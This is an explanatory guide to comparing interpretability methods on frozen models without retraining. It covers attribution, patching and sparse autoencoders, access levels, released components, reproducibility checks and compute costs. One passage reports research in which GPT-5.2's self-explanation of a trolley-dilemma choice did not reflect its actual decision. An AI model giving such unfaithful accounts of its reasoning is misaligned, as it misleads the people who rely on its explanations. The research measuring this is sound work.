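# How to compare existing interpretability methods without retraining any model

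## Explanation methods, and what "without retraining" excludes

Interpretability research tries to explain why a machine-learning model produces its outputs. A neural network computes each output from millions or billions of numerical weights set during training, and nobody can tell why it produced a particular output just by reading those numbers. Researchers have developed dozens of explanation methods, most of which are *post-hoc*. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes post-hoc methods as taking the trained model as it is and constructing an explanation after it makes a prediction. The alternative is to design a model from the start so that people can inspect how it works.

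Post-hoc methods often contradict each other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a test of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical ordering of the features. Anyone who relies on an explanation therefore needs a way to choose between methods. One way is to run several methods on the same *frozen model*, whose weights stay unchanged throughout the comparison, and score the explanations they produce.

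### The main families

Many methods produce a *feature attribution*, which gives each input feature (such as a word, a pixel, or a table column) a number for its importance to one output. That output, the *target score*, must also be a single number, such as the probability of the class "wolf".

Gradient methods start from the rate at which the target score changes when a feature changes slightly. Gradient times input multiplies this rate by the feature's value, much as an analyst of a linear model multiplies a coefficient by the value it applies to. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show where this goes wrong. Take a function that rises with x from 0 to 1 and stays flat once x has passed 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x receives no credit, although x alone moved the score from 0 to 1. Their own method, integrated gradients, adds up the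 gradients along the straight line from a *reference input* x′, an "empty" input such as a black image, to the actual input x:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with 0 as the reference, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the attribution to x is 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′).

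Removal and sampling methods remove features from an input and record how the model's output changes. The simplest is occlusion, which *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied to images by sliding a grey square across the picture. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which runs the model on many variants of one input with random parts missing. LIME then fits a small linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to the variants closest to the original, and uses the coefficients as the explanation.

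SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In the version that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, set out, the features are the players. A feature's share is the change in the score when it joins a set S of other features, averaged over all such sets:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

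Here F is the set of all features. In practice, v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their values and the remaining features take values from other data.

Attention weights take almost no extra computation to obtain, because a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, already computes at every layer how strongly each position draws on each other position. Some analysts read these weights as importance scores, but researchers have long disputed whether that is valid.

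The remaining families deal mostly with *activations*, the intermediate values that a network computes between input and output. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt again and overwrites one activation with its saved counterpart. If the output shifts towards "Paris", the component that produced the overwritten activation carries information about the landmark. Repeating this over many components can identify a *circuit*. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, defines a circuit as a set of nodes, such as attention heads, and the edges between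 them in the network's computation graph. Researchers who propose a circuit claim that it carries out one task.

A probe is a classifier that predicts a property, such as a sentence's sentiment, from activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) count this gap against probing as explanation in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separately trained network that approximates an activation as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. People or another language model then label the features. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) lists the approximation error among the method's limits.

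Explanations in natural language come from several sources. A language model can explain its own answer on request. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about an activation. A natural language autoencoder has one component that turns an activation into text and another that has to recover the activation from that text.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, from its *plausibility*, how convincing people find it. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome.

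*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from GPT-5.2. The model faced a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures since the numbers were equal. When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men, even though the numbers were still equal. A reader who saw only the first answer would find nothing wrong with it. Across ten models, about 6% to 15% of self-explanations misled all five predictor models that had to guess the explained model's answer to a related question. On balance, however, self-explanations helped the predictors, removing 11% to 37% of the errors they made without them.

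In an older, opposite case, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. When it mistook a husky for a wolf, LIME's explanation marked the background instead of the animal. That explanation is absurd as an account of what makes something a wolf, but it is right about the classifier. Before seeing explanations, 12 of 27 graduate students mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards 25 did, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

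Asking people which explanation they prefer would reward the wrong method in both cases. Jacovi and Goldberg rule human judgement out of faithfulness tests, arguing that a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds evidence that people often find a language model's self-explanation persuasive even when its prediction is wrong. Nobody observes the model's decision process directly, so faithfulness has to be measured through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so a single counterexample is weak evidence about whether a method is useful.

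### Three levels of strictness

"Without retraining" means that the model being explained is not retrained. The phrase does not specify what the explanation methods themselves may learn. Which methods can be included in the comparison depends on this.

The loosest rule, *frozen weights*, forbids altering the model but allows a method to train a *learned part* of its own, meaning anything it must train before it can explain. Suwa (2026), in *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability*, follows this rule by putting a small trainable layer in front of a frozen network for tabular data. The layer learns one weight per feature.

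A *released parts* rule admits a learned part only if somebody else has already trained and published it. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) followed this rule in *Retrieval is Enough*, where they compared their own method, HARP, with the largest public SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B and a published activation oracle. In HARP, a language-model agent searches a database of stored activations. The rule reduces the compute a comparison needs, but it makes the result depend on other people's choices. HARP did badly on summaries of congressional bills because its database held few legal texts. Balasubramanian and Feizi fixed this by indexing more of them, but an SAE or an oracle with the same gap would have needed new training.

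Under the strictest rule, *nothing learned*, a method may use the frozen model, some inputs and arithmetic.

| Method | What it needs besides the frozen model | Strictest level it can meet |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Access to gradients; a reference input for integrated gradients | Nothing learned |
| Occlusion | A filler value | Nothing learned |
| LIME | Many queries; a small regression for each input | Nothing learned (borderline) |
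| SHAP | Many queries; background data | Nothing learned (borderline) |
| Attention weights | Access to the attention layers | Nothing learned |
| Activation patching, and circuits found with it | Access to activations; pairs of prompts | Nothing learned |
| A model's explanation of its own answer | A prompt | Nothing learned |
| Sparse autoencoders | A dictionary trained on a large stock of activations | Released parts, if one exists for the model |
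| Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders | One or more fine-tuned language models | Released parts, if they exist for the model |
| Probes | Labelled examples | Frozen weights; nothing learned if the probe is a difference of averages |
| Distributed alignment search | Paired inputs and a hypothesis about the mechanism | Frozen weights |
| Post-hoc feature selection layer | Data on which to train the layer | Frozen weights |

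Several of these placements are debatable. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) write in *OpenXAI*, a benchmark of post-hoc methods, that LIME and SHAP "learn" a local explanation model. In a literal sense they do, since LIME fits a regression for every input. But the regression's only labels are the frozen model's outputs, and its coefficients are the explanation for that input and are not reused for the next. No explainer has to be trained beforehand. LIME therefore belongs with the methods that learn nothing, though anyone including it in a comparison should mention the per-input regression.

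Probes are harder to classify. Balasubramanian and Feizi list linear probes among the training-free techniques, but most textbook probes are classifiers fitted to labelled activations. The disagreement is largely about what "probe" means. HARP builds its probes by subtracting the average of one group of activations from the average of another, which takes no optimisation, whereas a probe fitted by gradient descent to thousands of labelled sentences is a learned part by any ordinary standard.

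Distributed alignment search clearly involves training, and the choice of level matters most for this method. Geiger, Wu and colleagues describe it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). It starts with a hypothesis about the variables a network computes, then uses gradient descent to find a rotation of the activations in which patching a few dimensions has the effect the hypothesis predicts. The method uses a rotation because networks need not keep each concept in a single neuron. In the paper's toy network for the logical "and", each of two hidden neurons mixes both inputs, so patching single neurons fails to recover the logic, but rotating the activations by 20 degrees recovers it exactly. When Mueller and colleagues compared methods for locating such variables, they supplied a training split. Distributed alignment search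 performed best, while SAE features did no better than raw neurons. A rule against any learning would have excluded the best method. However, including it makes the comparison uneven, because it receives supervision about the variable and an SAE does not during its own training.

SHAP needs background data, which it uses in place of retraining. Lundberg and Lee describe an older method, Shapley regression values, which trains a new model for every subset of the features; with 20 features, that is more than a million models. SHAP instead fills in the removed features with values from a dataset, so what it estimates depends on that dataset. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, point out that a different background distribution defines different target values, so two analysts with different backgrounds are not estimating the same thing. They show two SHAP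 runs on a credit model's refusal of one loan, with no overlap between the top three features in each run. Analysts generally draw the background at random from the training set, according to Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*. Someone without the training set can still run SHAP on substitute data, but will be estimating somewhat different values.

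### Why accept the restriction, and what it costs

The plainest reason to avoid retraining is cost. Madsen and colleagues pretrained their 8-billion-parameter language model on 1.2 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and few people who want to compare explanation methods could afford a run of that size. Retraining is also often impossible because the developer has published the weights without the training data or the code. Agarwal and colleagues supply trained models with their benchmark so that a newcomer can test a method without training anything.

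A better reason for an auditor to avoid retraining is that a retrained model is a different model. Training runs that differ only in their random seed can reach similar accuracy with different internal representations. Hwang and colleagues held the SHAP settings fixed and varied the training seed, and the explanations changed, generally more on the smaller datasets. If a bank wants to know why its deployed system refused a loan, evidence from a retrained copy may describe a mechanism that the deployed system doesn't have.

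The restriction rules out *retraining-based evaluation*, in which the evaluator removes the features that a method ranks highest, trains a new model on what is left and measures how far accuracy falls. Researchers disagree about how much this loss matters, but the problem that motivates retraining is real. With a frozen model, the evaluator can only test it on inputs with features removed, and Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that the score may then drop because the network was not trained on inputs like these.

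Ruling out retraining also excludes methods that change how a model is trained. Madsen and colleagues, the team at Guide Labs behind the model Steerling-8B, argue that these are the only dependable methods. In their view, ordinary training never gives a model a meaningful response to a missing word or a set of concepts through which its predictions pass, so post-hoc methods look for structure that training didn't create. They train Steerling-8B with masked words, which gives a missing word a definite meaning for the model, and route part of its computation through labelled concepts. Their argument is stronger against occlusion and SHAP with arbitrary filler values than against activation patching between two natural prompts, where the model actually computes each copied value. Jacovi and Goldberg had already objected that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" has to pass the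 same tests as a post-hoc explanation. An evaluator can run such tests on Steerling-8B by freezing its weights and scoring its built-in attributions against LIME or integrated gradients on the same outputs. But a bank or hospital that already uses another model cannot add such attributions to it without retraining it.

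## Which methods can be obtained and made to work

A method that suits the question may still be impossible to run on the model at hand, usually for lack of access to its weights. Companies that sell a model's answers mostly keep the weights on their own servers and offer the model through an API, a service that takes a prompt over the internet and returns the output. People outside the company can run only the methods that work from what the API returns.

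### Levels of access

Each row of this table adds to what the rows above it allow.

| What the evaluator can get | Methods that become possible |
|---|---|
| The text of the answer | The model's explanation of its own answer; occlusion, LIME and SHAP on probabilities estimated from repeated queries |
| Output probabilities | Occlusion, LIME and SHAP without the repetition |
| Gradients | Gradient times input, integrated gradients |
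| Activations, to read | Attention weights, probes, and any released SAE, activation oracle or natural language autoencoder that fits the model |
| Activations, to overwrite | Activation patching and the circuits found with it |
| Full weights | All of these, plus training new learned parts |

Removal methods are awkward to run at the text-only level because they explain a numerical output, and the evaluator sees only text. The evaluator can estimate the probability of an answer by asking the same question many times. If a model answers "yes" half the time, 100 repetitions estimate that probability with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05. Removing one word from a long prompt may well change the probability by less than that. Halving the error takes four times as many queries, and LIME and SHAP need a separate estimate for every variant of the input they construct.

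Services that return probabilities often return them only for the few most likely tokens. If removing a word makes the token under study much less likely, that token can drop off the list, leaving the evaluator without its probability when the effect is large.

Gradient methods need access to a language model's internals even though they explain its inputs. Words can't change by small amounts, so these methods take gradients with respect to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model, and combine the results into one number per token. Commercial APIs don't normally expose these embeddings or gradients, so in practice getting them requires the model's weights, which also give access to activations.

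Hosted research services are a partial exception. Neuronpedia, an open-source interpretability platform, runs models on its own hardware and lets anyone inspect and alter their activations through a web page or an API. According to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, users need no GPU, the type of chip on which these models run. But they can use only the models on offer, and they can't control when the service changes.

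So outsiders can run most methods only on *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the trained weights for download. These models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on an index of benchmark results and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

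For interpretability, the effective lag is longer because few people can run the largest open models. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, is a download of about 1.56 terabytes, and the setup Mozilla describes for serving it has 64 or more AI chips, as Tom's Hardware reported in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In Mozilla's figures, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one GPU scores 23 points below. Neuronpedia lists neither Kimi nor Ergo, and most of the models it does list have fewer than 35 billion parameters. A comparison that depends on published learned parts has to use models like these.

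### Which learned parts exist

The largest stock of released parts consists of sparse autoencoders. In symbols, an SAE turns an activation x into feature values f(x) and an approximation x̂:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The function σ sets most of the feature values to zero. Training fits both matrices to activations from one location within one layer of one model, so an SAE for layer 10 doesn't work at layer 30, and an SAE for Gemma doesn't work for Llama. The most common location is the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. Others are the outputs of a layer's attention heads and of its MLP, the block that processes each token separately. A *transcoder* has the same form as an SAE but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. It therefore describes a step of computation, which makes it useful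 for tracing circuits.

Google's second suite, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), is the most complete. It has SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The SAEs cover all three positions. Every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 features, and each size comes in two versions, with about 10 or about 100 features active at a time. Four layers in each model have more options, including residual-stream dictionaries of up to a million features. At these layers, one combination of width and sparsity also comes in several random seeds, so an evaluator can check how much an explanation depends on the seed. The two smallest models also have cross-layer transcoders, which model the MLPs of all layers jointly. Everything is available for both the base and instruction-tuned models.

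Alibaba's Qwen team released *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which has 14 groups of SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The SAEs cover every layer, but only the residual stream. All the models except Qwen3.5-27B are base models, which matters for explaining a chatbot because instruction tuning changes a model's weights. McDougall and colleagues cite evidence that most SAE features carry over between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, though they still fine-tuned their own SAEs on chat data. Using a base-model SAE on a chat model is defensible, but the results have to be labelled as coming from an SAE trained on the base model.

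*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fills part of this gap with SAEs for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, trained on the public FineWeb-Edu dataset. It also compares the main open suites. Both Gemma Scope suites and *Qwen-Scope* were trained on their companies' private text, so outsiders cannot repeat the training or check whether it left out some kind of text. Llama Scope, a suite for Llama 3.1 8B, was trained on the public SlimPajama dataset.

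Released SAEs also need their input prepared in different ways. Some activations are hundreds of times larger than the rest, especially at the first token of a text, and the suites handle these differently. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that both Gemma Scope suites and Llama Scope leave out the tokens that mark the start and end of a text. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 need each activation centred and rescaled first. *Qwen-Scope* drops activations above a certain size, but its release doesn't specify the threshold, so an evaluator has to choose one. An SAE given the wrong input still returns a list of features, and nothing in the list shows that the input was wrong.

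Fewer parts are available for other methods. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced two such autoencoders on Neuronpedia in May, both trained by Anthropic. One reads a single layer of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B, and the other reads a single layer of Llama 3.3 70B. The default limit is 120 requests an hour of up to 16 tokens each, or at most 1,920 tokens an hour. Neuronpedia has also published downloadable weights for the components that write the text. Lin and Chanin warn that the autoencoders can confabulate and ask for evaluations that are hard to game. In July, Neuronpedia added an autoencoder for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its staff found that this autoencoder worked for simple concepts, but they could not reproduce more complex results, such as a model planning a rhyme in advance.

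The Jacobian Lens, a method from Anthropic, lists the concepts active in a model at a given token, even when the model doesn't write them. When a Qwen model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, and "spiders" is at the top of the lens's list. Somebody has to fit the lens to each model, so it counts as a learned part here. By July 2026 Neuronpedia offered fitted lenses for 36 models, the largest a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The catalogue changes quickly. Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced an improved version of the lens in October and another kind of lens in November. A comparison should therefore give the date of its search for parts.

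### Drawing a method-by-model grid

With this much variation, the easiest way to see which comparisons are possible is a grid with methods as rows and models as columns. Each column should be one exact set of weights, with base and instruction-tuned versions kept apart. Each cell records whether the method can run on that model and, if the method has a learned part, that part's layer and position. The small example below is based on the suites' own papers and Neuronpedia's catalogue.

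| Method | Gemma 3 27B (instruction-tuned) | Llama 3.3 70B (instruction-tuned) | Qwen3.5-27B (instruction-tuned) | Closed model, text-only API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own explanation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Occlusion, LIME, SHAP | Yes | Yes | Yes | On estimated probabilities |
| Gradient methods | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Activation patching | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sparse autoencoder | All layers, three positions | One release, by the company Goodfire | All layers, residual stream | No |
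| Natural language autoencoder | One layer, labelled 41 | One layer, labelled 53 | Not among the launch models | No |

Every method in the grid can be compared on Gemma 3 27B, and possibly on Llama 3.3 70B if the Llama SAE sits at or near the layer that the natural language autoencoder reads. Adding Qwen3.5-27B rules out the natural language autoencoder, and adding the closed model leaves only self-explanations and the removal methods. Since adding models generally reduces the number of shared methods, anyone evaluating natural language autoencoders should accept a single model and keep every method. To test whether a ranking holds across models, a comparison should drop the methods that are available for only a few of them.

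Even in a full column, the methods may read different layers. On Gemma 3 27B, the natural language autoencoder is labelled 41, while *Gemma Scope 2* has its wider choice of SAEs at layers 16, 31, 40 and 53. The million-feature dictionary and the extra random seeds therefore seem to be one layer off. But McDougall and colleagues number the layers from 0, so if the label 41 counts from 1, the autoencoder and the layer-40 SAEs read the same activations. The autoencoder's reconstructions can help settle the question, because they should be more accurate for activations from the layer on which it was trained than for those from the layer next to it.

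An empty cell should not count as a zero, and averages over different cells are not comparable. Suppose one method runs on three models and another runs only on the easiest of them. The second may have the higher average without being better on any model they share. The main ranking should use only the cells that all the methods share, and the report should list other results separately. An evaluator who needs a result for an empty cell can train the missing part, but the comparison then follows the looser frozen-weights rule and takes more compute.

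### Licences, versions and toolkits

The model and the learned part have separate licences. The SAEs and transcoders in *Gemma Scope 2* are under CC BY 4.0, which permits reuse with credit, while Gemma 3 itself is under Google's own terms. The newsletter article *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* lists Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and OpenAI's gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence, whereas Meta distributes Llama under its own licence. These differences hardly matter for a private test, but they matter more to a company that will use the result commercially or a researcher who wants to publish a fine-tuned part.

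Even when the licence is no problem, a comparison can become impossible to repeat if a model version is withdrawn or wasn't recorded precisely. The same newsletter reports that Anthropic had just retired two Claude models from its API. Nobody outside the company can now repeat an experiment on them. Open weights avoid this as long as the evaluator records which weights were used. A model's name isn't enough to identify them, since Neuronpedia lists two different Gemma 4 models under the display name "Gemma-4-E2B", distinguished only by their identifiers. The record should give the exact revision of the model and of each learned part, the numerical precision, the library versions and, for a chat model, the template that wraps the user's text.

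Several toolkits can save an evaluator from implementing everything. This table's entries for attribution libraries draw on the survey in *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), which also introduces a toolkit of the same name.

| Toolkit | What it offers | What it lacks for a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Captum | 22 attribution methods | Only two evaluation metrics and no benchmark |
| Inseq | Attribution for models that generate text | Built-in metrics |
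| Quantus, OpenXAI | Evaluation across several types of data | Metrics designed for text |
| M4 | Faithfulness scores for images and text | Scores for plausibility or complexity |
| EvalxNLP | Eight attribution methods, with metrics for faithfulness, plausibility and complexity | Anything beyond text classification |
| TransformerLens, nnsight | Reading and overwriting a language model's activations | Scoring of attributions |

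*M4*, by Li, Du and colleagues, offers five scores, four of which work on existing models without retraining. The fifth requires the evaluator to train new models on images with planted patches. The paper's text experiments use BERT and similar classifiers, which are much smaller than current chat models.

Several of these libraries may be too old to work with current models. OpenXAI dates from 2022, and Quantus, Inseq and M4 date from 2023, before any model in the grid above existed. The paper that introduced a toolkit isn't evidence that the toolkit still works, so an evaluator should check the date of the last release, install the toolkit alongside a current version of PyTorch (the software that runs most of these models) and test whether it loads the chosen model. If it doesn't, the library may still serve as a reference for small models.

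The upkeep of tools for activations is better documented. In January 2026 Neuronpedia described SAELens, a library for training and using SAEs, as actively developed, and by July outside contributions had surged. Neuronpedia also credits Michael Hanna with keeping circuit-tracer, a tool for drawing circuits, up to date. The newest tool is interp-engine, which Lin released in August 2026 (*Introducing: interp-engine*). It has 34 standard *hook points*, places where a user can read or overwrite a value, with the same names in every supported model from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. Without such a standard, "layer 20, after attention" can refer to different values in different libraries.

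### What people found when they reran published work

A method that installs and runs may still not do what its paper describes. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) recounts how Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers without consulting their code. He replicated 63.5% of them, counting a paper as replicated if at least 75% of its claims held up. The rate rose to 85% when the original authors helped, which suggests that many failures came from missing details rather than false results. Clear writing was the best predictor of success.

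Code would supply many of those details, but it is becoming harder to get. Hicsonmez and colleagues counted accepted papers at five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that the share with public code fell at all five in 2025. They add that published code often differs from the paper it accompanies. Some settings appear only in the code, and some processing steps used to produce the reported results appear in neither the code nor the paper.

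Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, illustrate this for a single explanation method. The original paper, by Hu and colleagues, dealt with heat maps that mark the parts of an image a vision transformer relies on. Small, deliberately chosen changes to the image can distort these maps. Hu and colleagues proposed adding random noise to the image and then removing it with a diffusion model, a network trained to clean up noisy images, before the image is passed to the transformer. The transformer stays frozen and the diffusion model is a published learned part, so the method could be included in a comparison under the released-parts rule.

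The replicators could not repeat the experiments on two of the datasets, COCO and Cityscapes, because scripts and trained weights were missing and they lacked the computing power to train the models themselves. For the other experiments, they had older code from another group and a demonstration that produced example pictures. They added the noise-and-clean step and the attack to the older code themselves, copying settings from the demonstration, which averaged ten noisy copies of an image for its pictures before the attack and two otherwise. They used 4,000 of the 50,000 available images in the classification test and ran all experiments with a single random seed.

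Their results broadly agreed with the original. This is good evidence for the direction of the effect but weaker evidence for its size, because nobody outside the original team knows whether the published numbers came from the demonstration's settings. However, Kurek and colleagues could not verify either of the two theorems they examined as originally stated. They found a counterexample to one, and the proof of the other relied on "utility robustness", a criterion that the original paper never defined.

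They also objected to the original's definition of "faithful". Hu and colleagues require that, for any slightly altered image, the k most important regions stay largely the same and the prediction barely changes. Both conditions concern stability. A method that returned the same heat map for every image would fully satisfy the condition on regions but reveal nothing about the model. Papers can use "faithfulness" for different properties, so someone choosing methods from the literature has to look up what each paper measured.

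In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) report the broadest test so far of work on a model's internal components. They built an AI agent that evaluates interpretability research by running its code. The agent received 30 pieces of research: ten AI-written replications of known papers, ten AI-written studies of open questions, and ten code repositories by human researchers. It filled in yes-or-no checklists on whether the claims matched the evidence, an independent rerun gave the same results, and the findings held for new data or another model. Each evaluation ran three times, and an item passed only if it passed every time. Human experts took an average of 2.2 hours per task to fill in the same checklists.

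The agent caught 67 of the 87 failures that the humans identified, and it reported 51 more. Its verdicts agreed with the humans' more than 80% of the time. When Bai and colleagues took away its ability to run code, or let it read only the final report, agreement fell to about 45%. More than 90% of the 30 projects had at least one reproducibility failure.

The problem is less serious than that last figure suggests. Twenty of the projects were written by AI agents, and a project counted if it failed just one of many items. Many of the faults were simple, such as missing packages or arrays of the wrong shape, and the research agents often fixed these a few steps later. The experts were also three of the paper's authors, and only one of them judged each project. But some faults did affect results. One AI-written study reported a correlation of 0.66 for the circuit it had found, and all three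 reruns gave 0.72. The study had calculated its figure on only part of its examples, which reading the report would not have revealed. The reruns made the circuit look better, but a difference of 0.06 could easily decide a comparison between two circuit-finding methods.

### Checks before a method enters

A few quick checks catch many of these faults. They should come before any scoring, because a low score can result from a faulty implementation as well as from a bad method.

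The most direct check is to reproduce a published number with the original model, data and settings, choosing one that depends on the steps most likely to go wrong. For an SAE, the average number of active features is a convenient choice. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measured averages of 38.3 and 76.1 for two Gemma Scope SAEs labelled 36 and 70 in the release. Differences of that size are normal when the test text differs from the original. A count several times the label would suggest the wrong layer or a missed preprocessing step.

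Another check uses a model simple enough to explain by hand. Take F(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 and the input (2, 1), where F is 5. Gradient times input must give 6 for x₁ and −2 for x₂, and integrated gradients must give the same values with (0, 0) as the reference input. LIME should come close to these values if it replaces removed features with zeros, although the penalty that many implementations put on large coefficients will pull both towards zero. SHAP compares the input with the background data instead of with zeros. If the two features average 1 and 3 in that data, SHAP must give 3 × (2 − 1) = 3 for x₁ and −2 × (1 − 3) = 4 for x₂.

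The second feature thus receives −2 from one correct method and +4 from another. Its value of 1 lowers the output compared with a value of zero, but raises it compared with the average value of 3. Anyone who saw the two explanations without their reference inputs might conclude that one library had a bug.

The same function can test activation patching if x₁ and x₂ are treated as hidden values. Changing x₁ from 2 to 5 must raise the output by 9. Testing on a linear model reveals swapped features, wrong signs and forgotten reference inputs, but it cannot reveal a method's weakness on nonlinear functions, so gradient times input passes perfectly.

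Some methods also produce attributions that should add up to a particular total, which the evaluator can check on the real model. For integrated gradients, the total is F(x) − F(x′). For SHAP, it is the output minus the average output on the background data. In this example that is 5 − (−2) = 7, which matches the sum of the attributions, 3 + 4. Occlusion and LIME attributions don't have to add up to a particular total, so a mismatch isn't evidence of an error.

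With integrated gradients, a wrong total often means the program took too few steps along the line from the reference input. In the earlier example of a function that rises to 1 and then stays flat, the correct attribution at x = 2 is 1. If the program samples the gradient at five evenly spaced points ending at x, only two of them fall on the slope, and the total is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With 101 points it is 0.99. Another common cause is that the library explains a logit, the model's raw score for an answer, while the evaluator compares the total with a probability. But a correct total doesn't prove that the individual attributions are right. In the linear example, a program that mixed up the two features and returned −2 and 6 would still produce the required total of 4.

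Comparing two libraries can catch errors of that kind on models too complicated to work out by hand. Both libraries must be given the same model, target score and reference input, or the comparison will only reveal differences in their defaults. They must also be independent. Dhaini and colleagues built EvalxNLP's gradient methods on Captum, so agreement between those two libraries is weak evidence that the results are correct. InterpretDL, the separate Baidu library that M4 uses, is a better choice to compare with Captum.

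Activations need to be checked in the same way. TransformerLens, for instance, can rescale and recentre a model's weights in a way that changes the intermediate values but not the outputs, so an SAE trained on the original values would receive the wrong input. Lin's team checked interp-engine against other libraries on more than 50 models and found several cases where another library's output was wrong. If two libraries disagree, the evaluator can compare each one's activations with those of the developer's original code, layer by layer, to find where they first differ.

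## What each method costs to run and connect

A method that passes these checks may still take too much compute to run on hundreds of inputs. Researchers usually measure this compute in passes through the model. A forward pass computes the output from an input, and a backward pass works back from the output to compute gradients. According to *There is More to Attention* (2025), which timed explanation methods on vision transformers, a backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass. Running one of each therefore takes about as long as three forward passes.

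### Passes per explanation

The last column of this table converts everything to forward passes, assuming a 100-token input and a model with 1,024 attention heads, as in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Passes for one explanation | Example, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1 forward | 1 |
| Reading a released SAE | 1 forward, plus the SAE's encoder | Slightly more than 1 |
| Gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | 3 |
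| Attribution patching, all heads | 2 forward, 1 backward | 4 |
| Occlusion | n + 1 forward for n features | 101 |
| Integrated gradients | m forward, m backward for m steps | 150 with 50 steps |
| LIME | 1 forward per variant | 1,000 with 1,000 variants |
| Activation patching, every head | 1 forward per component, plus 2 unpatched runs | 1,026 |
| Sampled SHAP | 1 forward per sample | 2,000 with 2,000 samples |
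| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ forward for n features | About 10³⁰ |

To explain its own answer, a model runs one forward pass for each token of the explanation. Each pass takes little compute because the model reuses stored results for earlier tokens.

Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for 100 tokens but feasible for tabular data with few features. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026), who compared five post-hoc methods on a benchmark with known explanations, found exact methods infeasible beyond 10 features. Yet 10 features have only 1,024 subsets, fewer than the 2,000 samples in the table above. That table assumes a single filler value. If SHAP instead averages over 100 background rows for each subset, 1,024 subsets require 102,400 passes and 2,000 samples require 200,000.

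Libraries also define a sample differently. Sarpong and Commey give the compute needed for sampled SHAP as the number of samples times the number of features. That formula fits versions that sample orderings of all the features and add the features one at a time. Versions that sample subsets of features need one model pass per subset.

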